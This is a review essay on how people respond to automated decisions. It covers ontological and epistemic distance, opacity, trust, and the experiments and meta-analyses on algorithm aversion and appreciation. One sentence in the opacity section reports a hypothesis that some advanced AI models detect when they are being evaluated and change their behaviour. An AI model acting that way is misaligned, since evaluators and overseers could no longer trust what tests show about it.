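# Distance between people and algorithmic decisions, and how it shapes trust in automated outcomes

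## Two kinds of distance, and three responses to an automated decision

Banks, welfare offices, courts and hospitals use computer systems to decide about people, or to advise the staff who decide. Some are short formulas that add up points, and others are machine-learning models, which derive their own rules from large sets of past cases. Psychologists, philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have studied when people go along with a system's output and when they resist it, and much of what they have found concerns the distance between the people and the system.

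A woman applies online for a loan to replace her car. The bank's software combines her income, debts and payment history into a score, which falls below the bank's cut-off. A few seconds later she gets a message that the bank can't offer her credit, with no reason given.

Ontological distance is how different in kind from a human a person believes the decision-maker to be, especially in whether it thinks, feels and can answer for what it does. When software decides a woman's loan application, she may object that a machine cannot understand why she missed two payments in the month her father died. She may also be glad that no loan officer had the chance to dislike her accent. Both are reactions to the kind of thing that made the decision. Epistemic distance is how far a person is from knowing how a decision was made and being able to check it. The applicant doesn't know which facts counted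 against her, or whether the software had the right figure for her debts.

Either kind of distance can be large while the other is small. If the bank published its points table and pass mark, a machine would still decide, but the applicant could work out the result herself. A branch manager who turns her down with "not at this time" is human but gives her no reason. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out that opacity is a problem with human decision-makers too. The two names label two lines of research, and no established theory connects them.

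### Where people draw the line between humans and computers

Ontological distance depends on what people believe about machines, so one way to study it is to ask them. Guzman (2020), in *Ontological Boundaries Between Humans and Computers and the Implications for Human-Machine Communication*, analysed interviews with 73 American adults recruited in libraries, transit stations and other public places in a large Midwestern city. The interviews came from two projects, one on voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and one on software that writes news stories. Her question was how humans and computers differ.

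Participants most often named intelligence and emotion as differences between people and computers, at 44 percent each. Autonomy came next, with 26 percent saying that people have free will while a computer does what its programmers tell it to do. Eighteen percent said that people make computers, and 14 percent said that people are users and computers are their tools. The last sizeable group, 12 percent, said that humans are more flawed. More than half of the participants gave at least two differences, and they often derived one from another. For example, one participant reasoned that a computer cannot feel because somebody programmed it.

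People who drew the same line between humans and computers could still disagree about which should make decisions. A participant whom Guzman calls Amy thought machines were better at very hard decisions because they see everything through "logic and rationality", whereas humans are erratic. Devon also thought computers lack emotion, but he saw this as a defect. He gave the example of King Solomon's proposal to cut the baby in half, which he said a computer would carry out and a person would find terrible. So believing that computers are fundamentally different from people does not determine whether someone will accept their decisions. Guzman connects answers like Amy's to S. Shyam Sundar's earlier work on the "machine heuristic", a mental shortcut by which people assume a computer is objective simply because it is a computer.

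The participants' beliefs also matched what they reported doing. Dolores, who thought computers were too rigid to handle anything outside their programming, avoided Siri. Nicki, who thought computers were more knowledgeable than people, used Siri to check what people had told her. Curtis would go to a computer for some things, but for advice on how to teach a lesson he wanted a teacher with twenty years' experience.

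These percentages come from a small, particular group in which two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree and most lived in the city. Guzman offers them only as a general sense of how common each view was. Nobody in the study faced a decision about their own money or liberty. The interviews also predate later, more fluent chatbots, though one participant, Rosa, already felt that Siri's jokes were "bridging the line" between technology and human emotion. Psychologists have since measured part of this boundary by studying mind perception, the degree to which people credit something with thinking and feeling.

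### Why a decision can be hard to know or check

Research on epistemic distance starts instead with the system and the institution around it. Researchers usually describe this distance as opacity, which keeps people from knowing the reasons for a result. Many draw on Jenna Burrell, who in 2016 distinguished three sources of opacity. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates them for automated decisions. A company or state may keep its system secret. The public may lack the technical skill to read its code. Or the system may optimise over so many variables at once that its scale and manner of working no longer match human reasoning.

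The refused applicant can't tell whether secrecy, complexity or her own lack of skill keeps her from understanding the decision, but each calls for a different remedy. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests addressing lack of skill with education and independent experts who would advise the people affected. It suggests addressing complexity with simpler models that people can interpret, even if they are somewhat less accurate. Secrecy is harder to remove because companies and governments have an interest in keeping it.

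Lawyers tend to regard secrecy as the neglected part of the problem. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that writers on "black boxes" overstate technical opacity, since a developer can disclose a good deal about even the most complex model. They worry more about deliberate opacity. Firms defend it by citing trade secrets or the risk that applicants will game the system, but either claim can hide a badly designed system. Cofone and Strandburg propose that firms start by disclosing how often the system errs, in which direction, and for which groups, since this reveals neither the formula nor a way to game it. If the errors were lopsided, the firm would then have to explain them or disclose more.

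*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives COMPAS as an example of a system for which disclosure should be enough. American courts use this commercial tool to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It is a statistical model that any reviewer with the right training could assess if the company disclosed it. Rost thinks disclosure becomes less effective with the most advanced AI models, some of which detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. He calls this a hypothesis and bases it on six cases that he rated alone.

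Training does not always help either. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that an expert who could in principle understand a large model may be unable to do so in practice, because it has too many connections and weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) for anyone to go through. The philosopher Paul Humphreys made a similar point about computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the output is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to that person if, given the person's nature, knowing them all is impossible. Most simulations are essentially opaque to humans. Each step may be trivial arithmetic, but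 the computer performs so many steps, so fast, that "no human can examine and justify every element" of what it did.

Humphreys's definition is relative to a person and a time, so it suits the loan, where the bank's analyst may know the model's design, the clerk only the score, and the applicant only the refusal. It also helps separate what is too complex to follow from what the bank has withheld. If the score is a sum of twelve items, a clerk can work through it with a pencil, and the applicant can't only because the bank hasn't shown her the items. A clerk couldn't work through a neural network with millions of weights by hand, even if the bank disclosed them all.

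*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) questions which elements of a process count as relevant in Humphreys's definition. If the computation is divided into a few large steps, a scientist can know the result of each, so the process no longer looks opaque. But if the steps are single additions, it is doubtful that every one of them matters. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had tried to repair the definition by calling a process opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart accepts that simulations are opaque in that way but finds the account too narrow, since someone could verify every step and still not see why the outcome arose. He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand *why* its outcomes arise. This fits the applicant better than the original definition, because she wants to know that the two missed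 payments led to her rejection and has no use for a list of a million multiplications.

People can, however, be justified in believing that a system works without understanding how it works. They used microscopes successfully without knowing the optics. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can establish the reliability of an opaque machine-learning method without looking inside it, so long as other methods provide independent checks on its results. The argument depends on those checks, and a bank is much better placed to make them than a loan applicant. The bank can compare thousands of past scores with what borrowers later repaid, while the applicant has only her own case and nothing to compare it with.

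### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Even if the bank has good evidence for its score, people may not trust it. Researchers have muddled the question of trust by using one word for several things. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological literature, distinguishes trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. Trustworthiness is whether a system deserves trust, and people can miss it in a system that has it or see it in one that doesn't. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on someone or something under uncertainty. Trusting behaviour, or reliance, is acting on an automated result, whatever one feels about it.

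People's stated trust in a system often doesn't match how they respond to it. Everett and colleagues cite studies in which people said they trusted a system and then did not use it. They also describe a cross-cultural preprint in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgments by similar amounts after advice from either. A survey about trust in the bank's software would therefore be a weak guide to how the bank's clerks use its scores.

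Many philosophers would object to the survey question itself. On a view that goes back to Annette Baier, trust differs from reliance because it can be betrayed and not merely disappointed. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) uses this distinction to argue that we can rely on AI applications but not trust them in the full sense. Anyone who can betray us must be able to choose otherwise and take responsibility for the choice, and AI applications can do neither. Koskinen argues that ordinary scientific instruments cause little trouble because someone whom colleagues can trust understands how the instrument works and takes responsibility for it. This arrangement fails with an essentially opaque system, since nobody fully grasps how it reaches its results. On this view, any trust the refused applicant has can only be in the bank.

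One reply is to adopt a less demanding definition of trust. In Koskinen's summary, Philip Nickel holds that we trust something when we believe that it is worth relying on and that we are entitled to rely on it. Under this definition, we can trust a machine. Everett and colleagues add that people do treat AI systems as things that one can trust, whatever philosophers conclude. In a preprint that they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon".

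The empirical point shows that psychologists have something real to measure, but it does not answer the philosophical objection, because people can have an attitude towards a thing that does not merit it. Nickel's account does answer the objection, but it uses a notion of trust thin enough to apply to a machine. That notion does not require anyone to answer for a refusal, which is usually what an applicant who feels wronged wants. Everett and colleagues record a related worry, that talk of trustworthy AI may shift responsibility from the developers to the system.

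### Operators, decision subjects and their responses

Two people may encounter the same score from different positions. A bank clerk who sees it before approving or refusing a loan is an operator, a person who uses an automated result to decide or act. The applicant is a decision subject, a person about whom the system or its operator decides. "Decision subject" is common in legal writing. Cofone and Strandburg use it for loan applicants and job candidates, whom they contrast with the "decision-makers" who develop and deploy a system. A clerk who uses the system may have had little say in how it was developed or deployed.

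Both the clerk and the applicant can accept, ignore or contest the result. Accepting it means letting it stand, as when the clerk acts on it or the applicant drops the matter. Ignoring it means carrying on as though the system had produced nothing. Contesting it means taking a challenge to someone with the power to change it.

If the bank's rules allow, the clerk can often ignore a score and approve the loan. The applicant gains nothing by ignoring a refusal. She can try another lender, but to change the first decision she has to contest it. *Conceptualising Contestability* attributes the difficulty of doing so to opacity, since a person who receives little information struggles to understand why a decision went against her, and so to challenge it meaningfully. The paper also cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman on an ontological obstacle, which is that people often regard technology as more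 objective than humans and are therefore less likely to question it. A low number of appeals is thus poor evidence that applicants find the decisions fair. Some may think so, but others may assume that a computer doesn't make mistakes, or may not know what to write on the form.

### When following the machine is the right thing to do

An operator's aim is appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. An invented example shows how hard this is. A clerk and a scoring system each decide whether to grant or refuse the same 100 loan applications. It later becomes clear which decisions were right.

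| Who was right | Cases | Correct if the clerk always follows | Correct if the clerk never follows | Correct with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the machine | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Only the clerk | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 70 | 90 |

A clerk who always relies on her own judgment gets 70 cases right, ten fewer than if she had always followed the algorithm. Algorithm aversion, the preference for human judgment over an algorithm that is at least as accurate, causes this sort of loss. A clerk who always follows the algorithm gets 80 right, but gets ten cases wrong that she would have got right on her own. This can happen under automation bias, when people use an automated cue in place of their own search for information. Nobody can get more than 90 right by choosing between the two judgments, because both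 are wrong in ten cases.

The clerk's skill can make a difference only in the 30 cases where she and the machine disagree, and the machine is right in twice as many of those as she is. If she overrides it in 12 of them at random, about four overrides should be good and eight bad, leaving her with 76 correct decisions, fewer than if she had never intervened. If she has useful information, such as a payslip that the software did not take into account, and eight of the 12 overrides are good, she makes 84 correct decisions. She follows the machine equally often in both scenarios, so a bank that monitored only how often its clerks override the score could not tell whether their overrides were helping.

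The clerk also needs more than an accurate opinion of the system. Everett and colleagues recommend calibrated trust, which matches how trustworthy the system is. If the system is right in 80 percent of cases and the clerk believes this, her trust is calibrated, but she still doesn't know which 20 percent are wrong. To find those, she needs information about the particular case, and epistemic distance limits how much she has.

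Much advice comes as a number rather than a yes or no, and then a person can follow it partly. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice, the share of the gap between a first estimate and the advice that a person closes after seeing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the clerk first puts the applicant's chance of default at 10 percent, the system's estimate is 30 percent, and she settles on 15 percent, the weight is (15 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.25, meaning that she moved a quarter of the way toward the system's estimate. A weight of 0 means that she did not move, 0.5 that she weighted the two estimates equally, and 1 that she adopted the advice. A negative weight means that she moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 that she moved past it. When the advice equals her first estimate, the weight is undefined because the formula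 divides by zero, although the agreement may well have made her more confident.

A mean weight of advice of 0.25 across 100 clerks could come from 100 people who each moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, or from 25 who adopted it completely and 75 who disregarded it. The measure also covers only reliance, not accuracy. The clerk who moved to 15 percent has a weight of 0.25 whether applicants like this one in fact default 10 percent of the time, in which case listening to the advice made her estimate worse, or 30 percent of the time, in which case she should have moved further.

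## Forecasting student success: why people drop an algorithm that errs

The clerk in the invented loan example would have done better by always following the scoring system than by never following it. Psychologists have been comparing experts with formulas since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert reads a file and forms a judgment, while in statistical prediction, a formula combines the facts in the file the same way every time. Meehl reviewed 20 studies of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas did better. In 2000, Grove and colleagues found a similar result across 136 studies of human health and behaviour, with the formulas doing 10 percent better on average.

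Meehl also noted that the experts did not believe it. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore think his book may contain the first scholarly mention of distrust in algorithms, and add that no one tested the idea for decades. The best-known test is *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who suspected that people turn against algorithms only after seeing them make mistakes.

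### The admissions task

In the first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of MBA admissions officers. They saw the files of real past applicants, which included test scores, interview and essay quality, work experience and parents' education. For each applicant, they had to forecast a percentile, the share of classmates that person would outperform. The measure of success combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer, and promotions and raises two years later. Participants also learned that the admissions office had a statistical model built from the same kind of data on hundreds of earlier students.

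Dietvorst and colleagues then randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw after each how the applicant had actually done. Another group saw the model's 15 forecasts and the actual results. A third saw both their own forecasts and the model's, and a control group skipped the practice. The next round had ten forecasts and paid $1 for each one within five percentiles of the actual result. Before it began, all participants chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten.

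People who had seen the model perform were much less likely to bet on it. Most of them bet on the human, whereas most participants in the control groups bet on the model, as Logg and colleagues point out. Betting on the human earned them less. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own.

Dietvorst and colleagues ran four more studies with the same basic choice. In Study 2, everyone saw both sets of forecasts, and only the payment rule varied. Studies 3a and 3b were run on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and used a new task, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Participants had ten practice forecasts and one paid forecast. In Study 4, each participant chose between the model's paid forecasts and those of a stranger who had taken part in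 Study 1.

| Study | Task | Human alternative | Participants | Model's average error | Human's average error | Link between seeing both perform and rejecting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MBA success | Oneself | 361 | 22.1 | 26.6 | 0.38 |
| 2 | MBA success | Oneself | 206 | 22.6 | 28.6 | No comparison group |
| 3a | Airline passengers | Oneself | 410 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 0.12 |
| 3b | Airline passengers | Oneself | 1,036 | 4.3 | 8.3 | 0.15 |
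| 4 | MBA success | A stranger | 354 | 22.0 | 26.6 | 0.23 |

Errors are in percentiles for the MBA task and in ranks for the airline task. The last column gives correlations, calculated by dividing the chi-squared value from each published significance test by the number of people compared and taking the square root. The correlations compare participants who saw both the model and the human with those who never saw the model. A value of 0 would mean that the experience made no difference to the choice, and 1 that it fully determined the choice.

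The effect appears in all four studies that could show it, but its size varies a lot. It is weakest in the airline task, where the model's error was about half as large as people's. This is consistent with the idea that a big enough lead in accuracy can make up for visible mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues assume that such a lead exists, though they did not find it. The airline studies also used different participants and a different subject, so the smaller effect may have other causes.

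Of the 741 people who saw both the model and the human perform, 83 percent saw the model do better. Among these people, for whom a bad run by the model is an unlikely explanation, the correlations shrink to 0.29, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.15 in Studies 1, 3a, 3b and 4. The correlation in Study 3a is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11), but the other three are. The results suggest that people often abandon a model they have just seen outperform a human, though the evidence is strongest for the MBA task.

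### What a mistake costs the model

Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the result to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver may stop using a satnav that picks a slow route but think little of picking one himself. The confidence ratings are consistent with this explanation. Watching the model lowered confidence in it in all four studies that varied whether people watched it. In Study 1, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. Watching the human lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4.

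The human was a stranger only in Study 4. This suggests that some of the leniency is towards oneself and has little to do with machines. Participants were also more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, although that comparison is between two separate experiments. But self-regard can't be the full explanation, because people who had seen the model perform chose it less often even when the alternative was a stranger.

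The phrase "the same mistake" also goes a little beyond the data, because nobody in these studies saw the same error attributed to both the model and a human. The model's errors were smaller than the human's, which makes the loss of confidence more striking, but people also began with more confidence in the model, so their confidence could fall further. After watching the model, they rated the two about equally. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human, so the ratings don't fully explain the choice. Either the ratings fail to capture how much people dislike a model they have seen err, as Dietvorst and colleagues suggest, or people choose the human by default when they are equally confident in both.

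Several psychologists had earlier proposed that people reject algorithms because they want perfect forecasts. Hillel Einhorn argued in 1986 that people accept that an algorithm will make errors but believe a human could get everything right. Study 3b tested this by asking how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank perfectly. Control participants guessed 30 for the model and 17 for themselves, while the true figures were 6 and 2. Every group thought the model was more likely than the human to be exactly right, so Einhorn's explanation does not fit these results. Even participants who thought the model would be perfect more often than they would were less likely to choose it if they had seen it perform (55 percent) than if they had not (63 percent).

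People did expect far too much of the model, though, and seeing its forecasts made their expectations more accurate. After seeing both sets of forecasts, participants in Study 3b cut their guess for the model from 30 perfect ranks to 16, which was still more than double the real number. In the MBA task, the control group expected the model to land within five percentiles 47 percent of the time, and those who saw both sets of forecasts expected 37 percent, but the model's average earnings imply about 18 percent. It was therefore reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in the model, but a mistake to switch to a forecaster who was worse.

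This result is awkward for a theory of epistemic distance. Practice with feedback let participants check the model, which the control group could not do, so they were closer to knowing how good it was. Yet they followed it less, even though they should have followed it.

### Can the machine learn?

Another old suggestion is that people think humans improve and algorithms don't. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the two on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). Participants rated the model better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently. They thought the human was better at learning from mistakes, with averages between 3.67 and 3.91, and at improving with practice. But these questions were exploratory and came after participants had made their choice, so the answers may partly have been justifications for it.

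*Watch Me Improve* (2021) reports a more direct test, an online experiment on advice. People relied equally on a human and an algorithm when the adviser was unfamiliar. Once they knew the adviser and had seen it err, they relied less on the algorithm than on the human, but this difference disappeared when the adviser showed that it could learn. The finding supports the idea that beliefs about learning matter. It does not quite prove that these beliefs cause the original drop, because evidence of improvement may reassure people whatever put them off.

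Longer experience can also reduce aversion to an algorithm. In *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) had participants forecast whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, with the help of an algorithm that was right 70 percent of the time. Participants got feedback after every round and were paid for good forecasts. Over the rounds, they judged their own ability more accurately and became less averse to the algorithm. In the MBA task, by contrast, 15 rounds of feedback had made people less willing to use the model.

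The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differed. Participants who predicted whether a share price would rise or fall could count their errors, since each forecast was either right or wrong. In the MBA task, nearly every forecast missed by some amount, so participants had to compare the average size of human and algorithmic errors in their heads. Participants in the share experiment could also change their minds between rounds, whereas the MBA participants made one choice for all ten paid forecasts. Perhaps people learn that an imperfect algorithm outperforms them only if the comparison is easy and they have time to make it.

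### Letting people adjust the forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tried a different remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). They reasoned that people may dislike being unable to step in when they think an algorithm has a particular case wrong. In the first of four studies, 288 participants used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to forecast how the student had done on a mathematics test. Everyone learned that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

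Among participants who could not change the model's forecasts, 32 percent chose the model over their own forecasts. When participants could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles, 76 percent chose it. When they could overrule it completely, but in only ten of the 20 cases, 73 percent chose it. A last group saw the model's forecasts and used them as they liked.

People who could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles moved it by only 4.7 on average. Their forecasts were more accurate, and earned them more, than those of people who had faced the all-or-nothing choice. They did better because most of the all-or-nothing group relied on their own forecasts, and the forecasts that group made without seeing the model's were 18.7 percentiles away from the model's on average. Small adjustments often make a good forecast slightly worse, but a company that allows them gains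 much more accuracy than it loses because its staff no longer ignore the model.

In a later study of the same series, letting people adjust the model's forecasts even slightly was enough to get more of them to accept it, and the size of the adjustment allowed made no difference. Another study found that people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, kept their confidence in the model after it erred, and were more willing to keep using it. Limiting how much people could adjust the forecasts led to better long-term results than letting them adjust freely.

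The participants behind the 32 percent figure had not watched the model fail. They had only read its average error. In the 2015 control groups, where participants had read a favourable description of the model, most chose it. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but reading a plain error rate may put people off in much the same way as seeing the errors. Cofone and Strandburg propose that firms publish how often their systems err. This would help people hold the firms to account, but if error rates do put people off, it might also lead operators to abandon a system that does better than they do.

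Attempts to repeat these experiments have had more mixed results. A paper by other researchers with the same main title as the 2018 study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compared giving users control over the outcome with giving them control over the process, by letting them choose the facts and algorithm used in the model. It reports that the benefit of letting people adjust the outcome only partly held up, and that the earlier results were difficult to reproduce.

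The teaching notes *Selecting a study for replication* list a 2021 experiment by Jung and Seiter as a replication and extension of the airline task from Study 3b. Jung and Seiter recruited 1,840 people on Mechanical Turk and added three workplace conditions to the original design. Some participants worked under time pressure, some only had to do their best, with no demanding accuracy target, and some could choose which data the model would use. Only time pressure reduced the aversion. Jung and Seiter had expected it to do so by lowering people's confidence in their own forecasts without changing their view of the model. Choosing the data did not help, which is a problem for any simple theory of control. People may want a say over the answer itself, not just over the data used to produce it.

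### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues found that people gave advice more weight when they were told it came from an algorithm, which suggests that people do not dislike algorithms as such. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, the average guess of 415 people in an older experiment, and the true weight was 164. Half the participants read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from past participants' estimates, and the rest read that it was the average of those estimates.

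The average weight of advice was 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. Since the information was identical, only beliefs about its source can explain the difference. Logg and colleagues call this algorithm appreciation. They found it again when 215 people forecast the chart positions of pop songs, and when 286 people predicted how attractive someone would find a possible partner. Other researchers, asked to predict the result of the attractiveness experiment, expected algorithm aversion.

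In this experiment, the algorithm label brought participants closer to sensible use of good advice. The advice was off by only one pound, so nearly all of them would have done better by adopting it outright. Their responses therefore don't show that they trusted algorithms too much. People commonly move only 30 to 35 percent of the way towards another person's advice, although they would usually do better by moving halfway, averaging their own estimate with that of one random adviser.

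Part of the appreciation for algorithms may be a sensible guess about quality rather than a liking for machines. People who read the label may suppose that an algorithm that "ran calculations" on people's guesses did something cleverer than averaging them. In another of the experiments, the human advice came from a single other participant, and it is reasonable to give a formula more weight than one stranger.

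Both papers can be right, mainly because their participants were answering different questions. In the 2015 studies, participants chose between a model and a human, usually themselves, and had to use the model for all their paid forecasts or none. Logg and colleagues compared two outside advisers, and people could move their estimates partway toward either one's advice. This design separates distrust of the model from confidence in oneself, since either may lead someone to prefer her own forecast. When Logg and colleagues made people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, participants' appreciation of the algorithm weakened.

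The other difference is experience. Participants in the photograph experiment got no feedback before they used the advice, and neither did the 2015 control groups, who mostly chose the model. Both sets of results show that people are fairly open to an algorithm they have not yet seen fail. Logg and colleagues complain that other writers cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, when its authors claimed only that people turn away from algorithms after seeing them err.

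In their last experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 national security professionals who make forecasts regularly. The professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice and were less accurate as a result. They are more like the people who would use such a system at work than the volunteers in most of the experiments are, so results from the public probably overstate how receptive operators are. The sample of 70 professionals, all from one field, is too limited to give a reliable estimate of the difference.

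### How general is the aversion?

By 2018, many studies had examined why people resist algorithms. *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* (2019), by Burton, Stein and Jensen, covers 61 articles and sorts the proposed causes into five themes, including people's expectations, their wish to decide for themselves, and their incentives. Since then, several groups have run meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments into one estimate.

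To combine a five-point rating with a weight of advice, one needs a common scale. The usual choice is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers:

d = (average response to the machine − average response to the human) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the square root of the mean of the two groups' squared standard deviations. In the photograph experiment, the weights of 0.45 and 0.30 had standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.35, which pool to 0.36, so d = 0.15 / 0.36 = 0.42. A positive d means that people responded better to the machine than to the human, and a negative d means the opposite. If the answers follow a bell curve, d also gives the chance that a randomly chosen response to the machine is more favourable than one to the human. This chance is 62 percent for d = 0.42, compared with 50 percent for d = 0.

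Three meta-analyses measure how people respond to machines in general. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) sorted experiments by the kind of decision. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) covered two decades of research on consumers. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) included only experiments that compared a machine with a human in the same role and were published in journals or conferences in the top half of their field by impact.

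| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | d | Chance that a random response to the machine is the more favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues: machine seems more capable, personal treatment seems unnecessary | 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 people, for this row and the next together | 0.27 | 58% |
| Qin and colleagues: all other decisions | See above | −0.50 | 36% |
| Zehnle and colleagues | 440 effects, 76,142 people | −0.21 | 44% |
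| Li and colleagues | 287 effects from 136 studies with 119,358 people | −0.15 | 46% |

On average, people respond slightly worse to machines than to humans. The difference is so small that if one response to each were picked at random, the response to the machine would be more favourable almost half the time. But the effects vary widely. In Li and colleagues' data, individual effects range from −2.04 to 1.53, and they attribute 93 percent of the variation to real differences between studies rather than chance.

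Qin and colleagues try to explain that variation with the capability–personalization framework. They argue that people prefer a machine if it seems better than a human at the task and the task does not seem to call for treating them as individuals. Otherwise, they prefer the human. Jackson Lu, a co-author, explains in MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) that people want a job done well and also want someone to recognise them as unique. This is supposed to be why many patients want a human doctor to look for skin cancer even if a machine is more accurate. But Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed one well-known set of medical experiments and found that people clearly preferred the machine when they knew it performed better.

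After removing eight outlying results, Qin and colleagues report in their supplement a d of −0.43 for decisions where the machine seems more capable but people want personal treatment. Where the machine seems less capable, d is −0.36 if people want personal treatment and −0.47 if they don't. So people appear to prefer the machine only when it seems more capable and they don't want personal treatment. The team also tested the more familiar idea that people accept machines for analytical work and reject them for emotional work. Thirteen people rated 93 kinds of decision on both qualities, but the ratings did not predict when people would prefer the machine.

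The framework fits the 2015 experiments rather well. Participants in the MBA task thought humans were better at treating each student individually and at finding underappreciated candidates. In the larger airline study, participants thought the model was better at treating each state individually, and seeing the model err did the least harm in the airline task. This interpretation was made after the fact, and the model's bigger lead in the airline task could also explain the pattern.

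The capability condition is also less informative than it sounds, because it is not surprising that people favour a machine they consider better than a human. The condition does not explain how they form that judgement, which visible errors can influence. The framework does not reliably predict individual results either. Even when both conditions hold, Qin and colleagues estimate that 80 percent of new results would fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so a new experiment could easily find mild aversion.

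### Why the averages differ

Zehnle and colleagues and Li and colleagues report averages over everything they pooled, while Qin and colleagues separate decisions of the kind that favours machines (d = 0.27) from the rest (d = −0.50). If 38 percent of experiments concerned the first kind, the overall average would be −0.21, as Zehnle and colleagues found. With 45 percent, it would be −0.15, as Li and colleagues found. This is only arithmetic, and the three teams did not use the same studies. But it shows that an average can change because researchers chose to study different tasks, even if nobody's feelings about algorithms changed.

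Some of the older findings may no longer describe how people respond to algorithms. The articles that Qin and colleagues pooled appeared between 2000 and 2022, before most people had used a fluent chatbot. Zehnle and colleagues found that responses have become less negative over time, especially in judgments of competence, and that the aversion is close to zero in the most recent years. Li and colleagues estimate that d rises by 0.02 with each later year of publication. If that trend continued, a gap of 0.15 would close in seven or eight years. Zehnle and colleagues also found smaller effects in more realistic experiments, which suggests that some of the aversion comes from asking people to imagine machines they have never used.

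The meta-analyses contradict each other on robots. Qin and colleagues found that people were more favourable to physical robots than to algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots. One possible reason is the mixture of settings, because a robot that carries plates in a restaurant is very different from one that drives a car. Li and colleagues found that human looks or human-like language made people less accepting, so making a machine seem more like a person does not reliably increase acceptance.

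Li and colleagues also found that people accepted a system less when it acted by itself than when it only gave advice, a difference of 0.34 on the d scale. Similarly, participants in the 2018 study valued even a small right to adjust. People also accepted the system less in moral and privacy-sensitive tasks. Paying people for accuracy raised acceptance by 0.36, while high reliability, meaning a low rate of error, made no detectable difference. That is odd if errors drive aversion, but being told that a system rarely errs is different from watching it err. In a separate experiment, Spiwoks and his co-authors found aversion more often in decisions with more serious consequences, where people would also lose the most by avoiding a better algorithm.

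None of the three averages measures algorithm aversion in the strict sense, which requires that the algorithm be at least as accurate as the human. Many of the pooled experiments measured only attitudes, such as whether people felt comfortable with a machine or thought it fair. Someone who prefers a human to a machine of unknown quality may not be making a mistake. The evidence that aversion is a costly error still comes from experiments like those of 2015, in which the model was more accurate and participants earned less if they ignored it.

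### How well remedies work

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on ways of reducing algorithm aversion. The average improvement was 0.23 in Hedges's g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. Changing the setting in which people and the algorithm meet worked better, at 0.55, than remedies aimed at the person or the algorithm. They recommend further tests of two inexpensive methods: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

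The 2018 result on adjustable forecasts looks unusually large by comparison. The rise from 32 to 76 percent corresponds to a d of about 1.05 by the standard conversion, more than four times the average effect of a remedy. A later replication confirmed the benefit only in part, so a company that let its staff adjust forecasts slightly would probably see a smaller gain.

A company should also consider whether it wants more use of an algorithm or better decisions, because the recommended methods make people more willing to use an algorithm whether or not it is good. Hearing that many colleagues found a scoring system useful would raise people's reliance on a bad system just as it would on a good one. In the 2018 experiment, relying more on the model improved forecasts because the model was more accurate than the participants, which Dietvorst and colleagues could establish beforehand from data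 on real students.

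## A simulated cockpit: why people follow a machine that is wrong

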